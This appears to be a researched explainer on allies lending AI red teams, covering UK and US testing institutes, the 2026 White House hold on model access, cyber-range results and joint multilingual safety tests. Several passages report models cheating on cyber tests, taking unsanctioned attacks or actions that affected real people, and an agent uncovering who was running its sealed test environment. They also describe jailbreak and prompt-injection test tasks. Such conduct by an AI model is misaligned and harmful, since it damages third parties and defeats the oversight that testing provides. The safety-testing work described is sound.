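# Lending red teams between allies to test frontier AI systems

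## What it means to lend a red team, and the terms used

A red team is a group of people, with their tools, that attacks a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses. Most red teams work for the organisation whose system they attack. Lending a red team means that one government, company or armed force supplies the team to an ally, which gives the team access to its system. In AI, the system is usually a frontier model, meaning a model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. The test is often a pre-release test, which takes place before the public can use the model.

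In November 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, published its findings from testing three models built by Anthropic, an American company. One of them was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. The test appears under the heading "Red Team" in *Updates on AISI's work*, a running list of the institute's publications. The testers wanted to know whether the models were misaligned, that is, whether they would pursue aims their makers and users had not given them. Anthropic had agreed to let the British team try to make its unreleased model misbehave.

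| Term | Meaning | In the Opus 4.5 test |
|---|---|---|
| Red team | People or tools that attack a system with permission, to find its weaknesses | AISI's testers and their software |
| Visiting team | The testers, with their tools, that one party supplies to test another party's system | The same AISI testers |
| Lender | The government, company or force that supplies the visiting team | The British government |
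| Host | The party that opens its system to the test; in AI, the developer of the model | Anthropic |
| Home government | The government of the developer's country, which may restrict who tests the model | The United States |
| Referee | A person or body, separate from attacker and defender, that sets the rules of a test and judges the result | Nobody: AISI ran the tests and judged the results |
| Opposing force | A military unit that plays the enemy in an exercise | None, since the term belongs to armies |

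AISI's testers come close to being an opposing force when they imitate a particular kind of attacker. For example, when the concern is a criminal with little technical skill, they write requests to the model as clumsily as that person would.

A home government matters mainly because it can obstruct an ally's access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, relay a press report that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

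### AISI and CAISI

Two government bodies appear in most of the AI cases. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it on 14 February 2025. AISI says it has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study from the London defence institute RUSI that Google helped to fund. AISI has no legal power to make a company show it anything, so its access depends on goodwill.

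Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

CAISI's name changed again in 2026. In October the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) named as a partner the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" (CAISSI), which is CAISI under a new name. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists CAISI's reports beneath a nearly unchanged mandate. For instance, its clause on hidden backdoors in adversaries' systems is the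 one that Hurel and colleagues quoted from CAISI's page, with "SI" in place of "AI". NIST also keeps a single news list for the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI and CAISSI. The wording changed because the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence, as Terrill (2026) explains in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. Nearly all of the centre's published tests bear the older name, CAISI.

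CAISI's mandate includes commercial aims that can conflict with its testing work. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also has orders to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and to help secure US dominance of international standards. CAISI is part of the home government when it tests an American model, but AISI works with it as an ally that has its own commercial interests.

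### What the testers look for

Much of the work concerns dangerous capabilities, meaning what a model could do to help someone cause harm. AISI's main concerns have been chemical and biological weapons and hacking. In December 2026, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that two OpenAI models had beaten the most difficult cyber range AISI had built. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for the model to break into.

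Harmful tendencies are a separate matter, because they concern what a model does when nobody has asked it to do harm. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than the company's earlier models had. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target relies on.)

Testers also look for failures in safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitors meant to stop people from misusing a model. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not keep it from attempting to break into systems.

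That same assessment shows why capability tests and safeguard tests need different set-ups. The testers also ran American models for comparison, with the safeguards switched off. A refusal is evidence that the safeguard works, but it hides what the model could do for an attacker who got around it. So a developer that wants a proper capability test has to hand over a more dangerous version of its model than the one it sells. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let the developers supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

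The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) describes several testing methods: large sets of questions that software marks automatically, longer tasks that the model carries out as an agent (acting step by step with tools), and studies of whether people do better at a task with the model than with an internet search. It uses the term "expert red teaming" only for tests in which specialists interact with the model themselves. They may walk the model through the known steps of a crime, or give it a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and see how far it gets.

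How deep any of this can go depends on access, for which Hurel and colleagues use the standard terms:

- With black-box access, testers send the model requests and see only its outputs.
- With grey-box access, they also see some of its internal workings, such as the scores it gives to possible next words.
- With white-box access, they see everything, including the model's weights (the numbers that training has set and that make the model what it is), its design, its training data and the records of its development.

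### Why a developer wants an outsider, and why an ally

Every large developer already has its own testers. Hurel and colleagues argue that even well-intentioned internal testers can have blind spots, because frontier development is fast and under heavy commercial pressure. An outside team brings different attacks and guesses about what might go wrong. AISI makes a similar case for its own work, and adds that developers can use the attacks AISI finds to strengthen their safeguards before release.

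Government testing also adds credibility, because the public gives a government's second opinion more weight than a company's claim that its own model is safe. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* gives public trust as one reason for the company's agreements with both institutes. But AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for an outside test to certify a model as safe, so a developer that treats an AISI test as a safety certificate is claiming more than AISI does.

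The reason that applies only to governments is that they have secret knowledge. To judge whether a model would really help someone build a weapon, a tester needs to know which steps are hard and who is trying to take them. Much of that is classified, so private testing firms mostly cannot get it. CAISI's taskforce on national security testing began with experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Security Agency, among others. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST.

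Red teams are lent between allies because testing exposes some of the most sensitive intellectual property in the industry, and Hurel and colleagues count exploitation by state-backed actors among the dangers. A rival's testers would be just as free of the developer's blind spots and probably more eager to find problems, but they would take what they learned home. An ally is safer mostly because it has more to lose. It wants to be invited to the next test, and a betrayal would put its government's other shared business with the home government at risk. Britain and the United States put some of this in writing in April 2024, when their two institutes agreed to test models jointly and to share access to them.

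### Three ways a test fails

A test can be unrealistic. It can leak secrets. Or the two sides can collude.

The result of an unrealistic test is weak evidence about a real attack, and it can overstate or understate the danger. One of the ranges that AISI and CAISI used on Kimi K3, called "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts. But the range has a planted way in, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the assessment concludes only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks.

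Underestimates are at least as worrying, because they can allow a dangerous model to be released. AISI estimated in 2024 that a light automated test takes one to two weeks from start to report, and that a full round of expert red teaming takes several weeks. A developer about to release a model may not want to wait that long. AISI also said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to draw out everything that a motivated attacker might. Scores don't always measure skill, either. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests.

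Leakage is the exposure of either side's secrets through a test. The host could reveal its weights, its methods and the list of flaws that the testers find. The visiting team could reveal its techniques, any intelligence built into its tests, and the test questions, which are of little use once a developer has trained a model on the answers. The system under test can also leak secrets. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, inside a sealed-off environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out the organisation's name, the identity of one of the people running it, and a timeline of some of AISI's research.

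Collusion is softening, staging or hiding results to the benefit of both tester and host. It can happen without a bribe, because the developer wants a clean result before its release date and a tester that relies on the host's goodwill to be invited back has a reason to be gentle. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) says that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors that the companies choose. "Entirely" is too strong because AISI and CAISI also test models, although the host chooses which testers to admit there too.

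Government testers also face pressure from another side. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that staff at CAISI were reporting informally to a White House office. ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, though NIST's news list shows it inviting comments on a draft testing guide until February 2027. None of this is evidence that anyone has softened a result, but it would make a softened result harder for outsiders to detect.

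These failures are hard to deal with because fixing one tends to cause another. Giving testers deeper access, fewer safeguards and more time makes a test more realistic, but it also increases what can leak. Realism carries other risks too. In the summer of 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents access to the internet during a hacking test, because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents used it against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened the controls. The tests are safer now, but the restricted agents have fewer tools than the attackers they stand in for.

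A developer worried about leaks will instead briefly admit a few trusted people on condition that they keep the results private. This makes collusion easier, because nobody else can check what the testers found. Publishing everything would make collusion harder, but it would also reveal the model's flaws to attackers and the test questions to every developer. Keeping the testers well apart from the host also has a drawback, because the developer's own engineers usually know best how to get full performance out of their model, and testers who refuse their help may underrate it.

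## British testing of American AI models before release, 2024 to 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing unreleased AI systems in the winter of 2023 to 2024, within months of its founding, according to its February 2024 progress report. At first, the British government lent the testers and companies chose whether to give them access. Over the next two and a half years, the American government joined, first as a partner in the testing and later as a gatekeeper.

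### The agreement of April 2024 and the first joint tests

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test advanced models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange expert staff. Sharing access was the most ambitious of these promises because the models belonged to neither government. An institute could not share access without the developer's agreement, so in practice each developer had to give both institutes access.

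The institutes first published joint results that autumn. They published their pre-release test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and their test of OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. The institutes worked as separate teams, each running its own tests in the same broad areas, and both compared the new model with models already on the market. The Sonnet tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards. The o1 tests covered the same areas except the safeguards.

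Neither model was far ahead of its rivals. The American testers found that o1 solved a few cryptography exercises that no other model had solved, but on most tests it did about as well as the best existing systems. Both institutes could routinely get past the safeguards on the version of Sonnet they tested.

Running two sets of tests costs more than running one, but it gives some protection against a lenient tester. If one institute had played down a problem, the other might well have reported it. The protection was only partial, because both institutes depended on the same company's goodwill.

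### Testing and repairing safeguards in 2025

In 2025 AISI and CAISI also helped Anthropic and OpenAI repair their safeguards. In September 2025 AISI described this work as ongoing voluntary collaborations. The developers provided "deep system access", as Whittaker calls it in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon.

The access Anthropic gave testers included early versions of the safeguards, versions of the model without them, and internal documents about known weaknesses. The testers could also see each exchange's scores from Anthropic's classifiers, which are smaller models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. This arrangement is closest to grey-box access.

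Testers who see the scores can judge how close an attack came to working, while an ordinary attacker sees only a refusal and has to guess. Testers with the scores therefore find weaknesses sooner, which helps developers fix them. But the time they take is a poor estimate of how long a real attacker would need.

OpenAI reported that it fixed, within one business day, flaws CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks for the user. Anthropic said it made a deeper change, restructuring part of its safeguards after the testers found a method that worked across many topics. Both accounts come from the companies, which had good reason to show that they solved problems promptly. Still, developers have good reason to invite the testers back if they learn of real flaws before criminals find them, whatever they think of government oversight.

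The AI Security Institute (AISI) can offer a lot of this kind of help because it has resources that few private testers could match. It puts its funding at £66 million a year and has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing.

The British government is less forthcoming about which models it tests. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their newest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the minister, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This discretion protects the companies' release plans, but it also means that outsiders usually learn that a developer has stopped cooperating only if someone involved tells them.

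### The home government becomes a party, June to August 2026

By 2026 the models had become much better at hacking. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", the cyber range that AISI and CAISI later used to test Kimi K3. No earlier public model had done so, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A model that can do this is useful to an intelligence agency, and its home government may not want foreigners to get early access.

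On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that provided for a voluntary preview of the most capable models, with the US government seeing them before any other "trusted partner". According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a classified threshold determines which models are covered. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) says the preview lasts up to 30 days before release and notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The idea that American agencies should look first was therefore official policy three months before anyone applied it to AISI.

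Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July, as Lawfare recounts. The company had launched Fable 5, a model for general use in the same class as Mythos, three days before the directive. RUSI gives two reasons for the directive: concern about technologies "essential to the national security of the United States", and disagreement over a suspected flaw in the model's safeguards that adversaries might exploit. Bloomberg described the action as a block on releasing the models to any foreign national, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

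The phrase "any foreign national" matters to a visiting team because American export law can apply inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a British citizen in its own office, the law can treat that as an export to Britain, known as a "deemed export". AISI announced an office in San Francisco in 2024, but a rule of this kind would put its British staff there in the same position as their colleagues in London.

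The reach of such rules should depend on what the tester receives. Handing over weights or design documents is clearly a transfer of technology. Black-box access seems more like using a service, because the tester sends requests to a model that stays on a computer in America and reads the answers. But Bloomberg described the June action as a ban on releasing a model to foreign nationals, which makes no such distinction. It could block a tester who only queries the model as well as a buyer who wants the weights.

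The US government's role grew over the summer. In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the White House was deciding which organisations could use the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until then, each company had run its own scheme for giving selected partners access to its strongest hacking models. The White House maintained that taking part was voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). By early August officials had also completed a framework for testing how well American models can hack. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) stresses that developers are not required to take part.

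The framework is voluntary as written, but developers are under some pressure to agree to White House requests. The same government had just taken two of Anthropic's products off the market for almost three weeks.

None of this, including whatever priority the June order gave to American agencies, shut out the British testers at first. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that AISI was still testing the company's Mythos 5 that summer with the model's hacking safeguards disabled.

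### Models withheld and access regained, September and October 2026

AISI reportedly did not take part in the pre-release tests of Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.1, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, both reported this on 9 September. Anthropic had hinted at the reason in its announcement of the model. It limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was working with the US government to bring in more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible.

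On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to the Reuters account in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

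The official explained that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Presumably this means letting American agencies use a model to find and fix holes in their own networks before anyone else can look for them. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That claim fits the text of the June order but not what had happened over the summer, when AISI was testing Mythos 5.

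It is less clear which models the request covered. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took it to include the models launched on 22 September and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. AISI published a new test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, during the hold, but the publication date does not show when the testers got the model.

The British response was mostly quiet. An unnamed official confirmed Politico's story to Bloomberg, and Henry de Zoete, who runs AISI, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model. Narayan privately lobbied the Americans to restore access, according to the Telegraph, which reported on 11 October that the White House had changed its mind. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises the Telegraph's story and lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google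 DeepMind as the companies whose unreleased models AISI could test again. Politico had named only Anthropic and OpenAI, so either the hold was wider than it first appeared or the Telegraph described its end imprecisely.

The next day, Narayan said on the record that Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access and that he was "very confident" of being able to test the latest models (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). But when Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

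No American official has publicly confirmed the reversal. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The evidence is therefore stronger for some parts of the episode than for others.

| Event | Who reported it | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
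| Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI | Kelly and Jones, 9 September | De Zoete acknowledged the lack of access |
| The White House asked companies to wait for US review | Politico, 24 September | An unnamed British official; neither the White House nor the companies commented |
| The White House dropped the request | The Telegraph, 11 October | Narayan, on the record, for AISI's access; nobody on the American side |

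Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's. But AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, so the gap for Anthropic's models was at least 32 days. It is also unclear whether American agencies still go first. The White House may have dropped its demand for priority, or it may only have promised to review models faster.

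The best evidence of access since then is AISI's test of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had the model from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. OpenAI published the model's system card, which sets out its risks, on 17 November, so AISI finished only a few days before the launch. The test shows that OpenAI gave AISI access to one model before release, but not whether Anthropic and Google DeepMind have resumed sharing theirs.

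### What AISI found in the Astra models

AISI published the results on 1 December. It had tested GPT-6.2 Astra alongside two other OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a new cyber range called Zero Energy. The range simulates the office network of a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from SpecterOps, an American security firm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

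Unlike AISI's older ranges, Zero Energy had no planted way in. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether a model could find a way in and use it without help. Each model started from a machine connected to the network, with no passwords, and was given only the goal of taking control of the research division's systems.

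| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A fault in AISI's equipment cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Headlines reported the fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9 points out that some coverage compared the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. That comparison makes little sense, because building a network and breaking into it are different jobs.

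Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence, but they don't prove that the model always succeeds. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of the same result. The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, is still far too large to be luck. AISI acknowledges that the older model might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or better instructions.

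The two Astra models' methods surprised AISI more than their score did. The models treated the network as a research problem, formed guesses about it, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. De Zoete wrote that AISI had expected the range to last much longer.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- No human or AI defenders were watching the network, although it had automated protection.
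- A configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of their reach at the start. In effect, they began as an attacker who already had a foothold.
- AISI had turned off some Windows security features that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September onwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

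*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) takes most of these from AISI's technical report, which states them openly. The range's small size could make it easier or harder to attack, since a larger network gives an attacker more ways in but also more to get lost in.

Other conditions, including the lack of internet access and human guidance, probably held the models back. A larger budget or better supporting software might also have improved their results. AISI therefore calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of what the models can do in a simulation, but it is harder to accept for real companies, because nobody knows how much the mistake in the set-up helped or whether an alert security team would have stopped the attacks. AISI plans to run the next version from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it,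 which should settle at least how much the mistake helped.

All of this depended on OpenAI's cooperation, because AISI tested the models with their hacking safeguards disabled, a version ordinary customers cannot get. Testing early also mattered, since a company can still change its launch plans before release. OpenAI told the Guardian that it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for risky hacking requests and extra vetting for people who want fuller access. AISI's test did not necessarily prompt these measures, because OpenAI was also running its own tests and rated the model "Critical" for hacking, the top level of its risk scale.

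AISI's results support that rating. Outside support is useful even when a developer's own verdict is severe, because a company could overrate its model as well as underrate it, and "too powerful to release freely" is also good advertising. The NCSC responded to the results by urging British organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. But AISI published two weeks after the launch, so its early test did not warn those organisations before the model came out.

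### Should the home government look first?

The December results help explain why Washington wanted access first. If a model can get through a well-defended network for $168, anyone who has it early can find holes that nobody else knows about. A government will want to look for those holes in its own networks before it shares the model. Giving more testers a version without safeguards also increases the risk that something will go wrong. AISI had provided an example in the summer, when Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

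The American government also has more power to act on what it finds. It can force a company to withdraw a model, as the action against Anthropic in June showed, whereas AISI can only advise the company and publish its findings.

These are decent reasons for a head start, but they fit the events of September poorly. Anthropic and OpenAI put three new models on sale on 22 September. Once anyone can subscribe to a model, withholding it from British testers protects only the version with the safeguards removed. The reasons apply better to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had restricted to American organisations, but a small group of government testers would be among the less worrying additions to the list of permitted users.

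Theft of the models is a larger danger. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told the Guardian that the AI companies' security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, a foreign intelligence service could get a model while an ally is still waiting for access, and the ally would then face attacks that use a system it had not been able to study. British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones, so a delay meant to give American defenders more time would leave British defenders with less time to prepare.

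AISI also loses some independence if the American government can cut off its access. Unlike CAISI, AISI does not answer to Washington, so its results are a check on the American government's judgement as well as on the companies'. That check is weaker if AISI has to please both the company hosting it and the American government, since both might prefer a report that draws little attention. The December results are some evidence against this worry, since AISI published an alarming finding about an American model within two months of regaining access. However, OpenAI had already announced that finding in its own rating, so the publication was not much of a test of AISI's willingness to report unwelcome results.

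Another weakness of the stated reason for the hold is that it sets no end point. No government can ever declare its systems secure, so a review that lasts until they are secure could last for ever. A deadline would meet most of the objections. The June order lets American agencies see a model up to 30 days before release, so they could have it to themselves for three weeks and still leave AISI more than a week with it before release. AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days, though that is short for a thorough test.

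## The joint tests of the international network of AI institutes

AISI's difficulties in 2026 arose because the models it wanted to test were secret and belonged to foreign companies. Britain and the United States also belong to a larger group of government testers that has mostly avoided these difficulties by mainly testing models that anyone can download. The group's three published joint exercises give unusually detailed evidence of how far two institutes can disagree about the same model.

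### The network and its change of name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued its mission statement on 21 November 2024, when its members met in San Francisco. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each takes part through its AI safety institute or another government office with a similar job.

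In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a sign of long-term priorities, while MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) emphasizes in its headline that "safety" was dropped. The new name fits the group's work, because in all three exercises the members mainly wanted to learn how to test models and treated the safety results as secondary.

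| | Pilot | Languages | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October to November 2024 | Up to February 2025 | Published July 2025 |
| Models tested | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Four, all unnamed |
| Material | Three public sets of questions | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts, ten languages | 156 fraud and leakage tasks in each of nine languages; 119 hacking tasks |
| Who ran the models | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore; Australia and Japan repeated one language each | Singapore for fraud and leakage; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |
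| Runs behind the main results | Not stated | One | One for fraud and leakage; ten attempts at each hacking task |

### The pilot of November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They used public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a marking scheme. They knew two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but used them anyway to see whether different teams would get the same result.

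The teams' scores did not match at first. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams even used the same eight examples, yet the Americans measured 96.4% and the Singaporeans 89.9%. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the teams then swapped code and logs and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on how much the model could write. After the teams corrected for this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. Working alone, Singapore would have reported more than two and a half times as many mistakes as it found after the correction.

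The teams differed on purpose when they ran SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text. Britain gave the model basic instructions and no examples, and scored it at 73.3. Singapore added four examples and got 77.5. The American team spent extra time tuning its instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning, and got 82.7. (These are F1 scores, which penalise both missing and superfluous words in an answer.)

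Both figures are valid. The British figure is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American figure is closer to what a determined user would get. A tester worried about attackers should care more about the American figure, since an attacker will tune instructions too.

The American team also ran a general-knowledge benchmark in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had given it worked examples in English for every language, so the test itself may have caused part of the gap. Members concluded that they needed native speakers.

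### Ten languages

Nine members supplied those speakers for the next exercise. The United States was not among them, although it had helped lead the pilot. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated about 700 English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though they translated only part of the set for a few languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break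 its rules. Singapore ran the prompts on both models and sent the answers to the institutes, where people marked those in the languages they knew. A third model also marked the answers, so that the institutes could find out whether marking could be automated.

On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. The report does not identify which model got which score. Results in most other languages were slightly worse than in English, and jailbreaks were the weakest area. In Japan's own analysis, attacks on one of the models succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the rates were 33% and 23%.

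The judge model disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. In these cases, the model under test had typically given a warning and then helped with the harmful request, and the judge passed the answer because of the warning. The true disagreement may be larger, because the human markers could see the judge's verdicts while they worked. Japan's institute recommended hiding the verdicts in future.

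The members also knew things that a translator might not. Canada's Cantonese marker pointed out that a prompt about infringing the copyright of *The Waste Land* tested nothing in Canada, because the copyright had expired there in 2016.

### Agents, fraud and hacking

The network published its largest exercise to coincide with a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The same nine members took part, again without the United States. The American contribution was CAISI's version of Cybench, a public benchmark, which was used in the hacking tests. The United States remained in the network. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting that December, and NIST (2026) said that the centre would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the group's discussions.

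Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report the results in two strands. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two models, A and B, simulated tools such as email and banking, and set them three kinds of task:

- A malicious user asks for something harmful, and the agent should refuse.
- An innocent user asks for something harmless, but a file or web page contains a planted instruction to steal data or money. The agent should ignore the instruction. Testers call this attack prompt injection.
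- An innocent user asks for something that the agent could easily do unsafely, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contains a password. The agent should leave the password out, or ask first.

Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average, with a range of 33% to 57% across the languages. Model B averaged 23%, with a range of 14% to 35%. These rates are far below those of the language exercise, though the models and tasks were different.

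Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. In one, the agent had to pose as customer service at Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, and send a customer a link to change their mobile-money PIN. Both models refused in English and complied in Telugu.

The pass rates reflect competence as well as safety. An agent could fail an innocent task because it could not use the tools, which happened in about 30% of such tasks in English. Incompetence could also raise the score. Both models resisted planted instructions better in Farsi than in English, but Canada's testers concluded that this was because the models were worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi. If so, the models will become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

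Britain led the hacking strand. The British, EU and Australian teams ran two open models, E and F, on 40 professional-level puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 79 easier ones from Intercode. In each puzzle the agent has to break into something and find a hidden piece of text. In one set of baseline runs, Model E solved 67.5% of the Intercode puzzles and 10.5% of the Cybench ones, while Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse what the agents had done.

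Part of that work was finding faults in the tests. One Intercode puzzle referred the agent to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file's name was "encrypt.py", and the mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. The analysts found signs of technical faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. A stronger agent could probably have worked around many of these faults, but the scores may understate what the two models could do.

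### How 25 tasks produced three different scores

The fraud and leakage strand produced a striking disagreement over the 25 tasks in which an innocent user makes a risky request. Singapore ran both models on these tasks in English and shared the records. Markers in Japan and Australia checked them, and Japan compared its verdicts with a judge model's.

| Who marked the records | Model A passed | Model B passed |
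|---|---|---|
| Japan's markers | 68% | 28% |
| Australia's markers | 72% | 12% |
| A judge model | 68% | 72% |

(Japan's institute warns that its letters may not match those in the rest of the report. But its scores on the other English tasks are so close to Australia's that it almost certainly means the same two models.)

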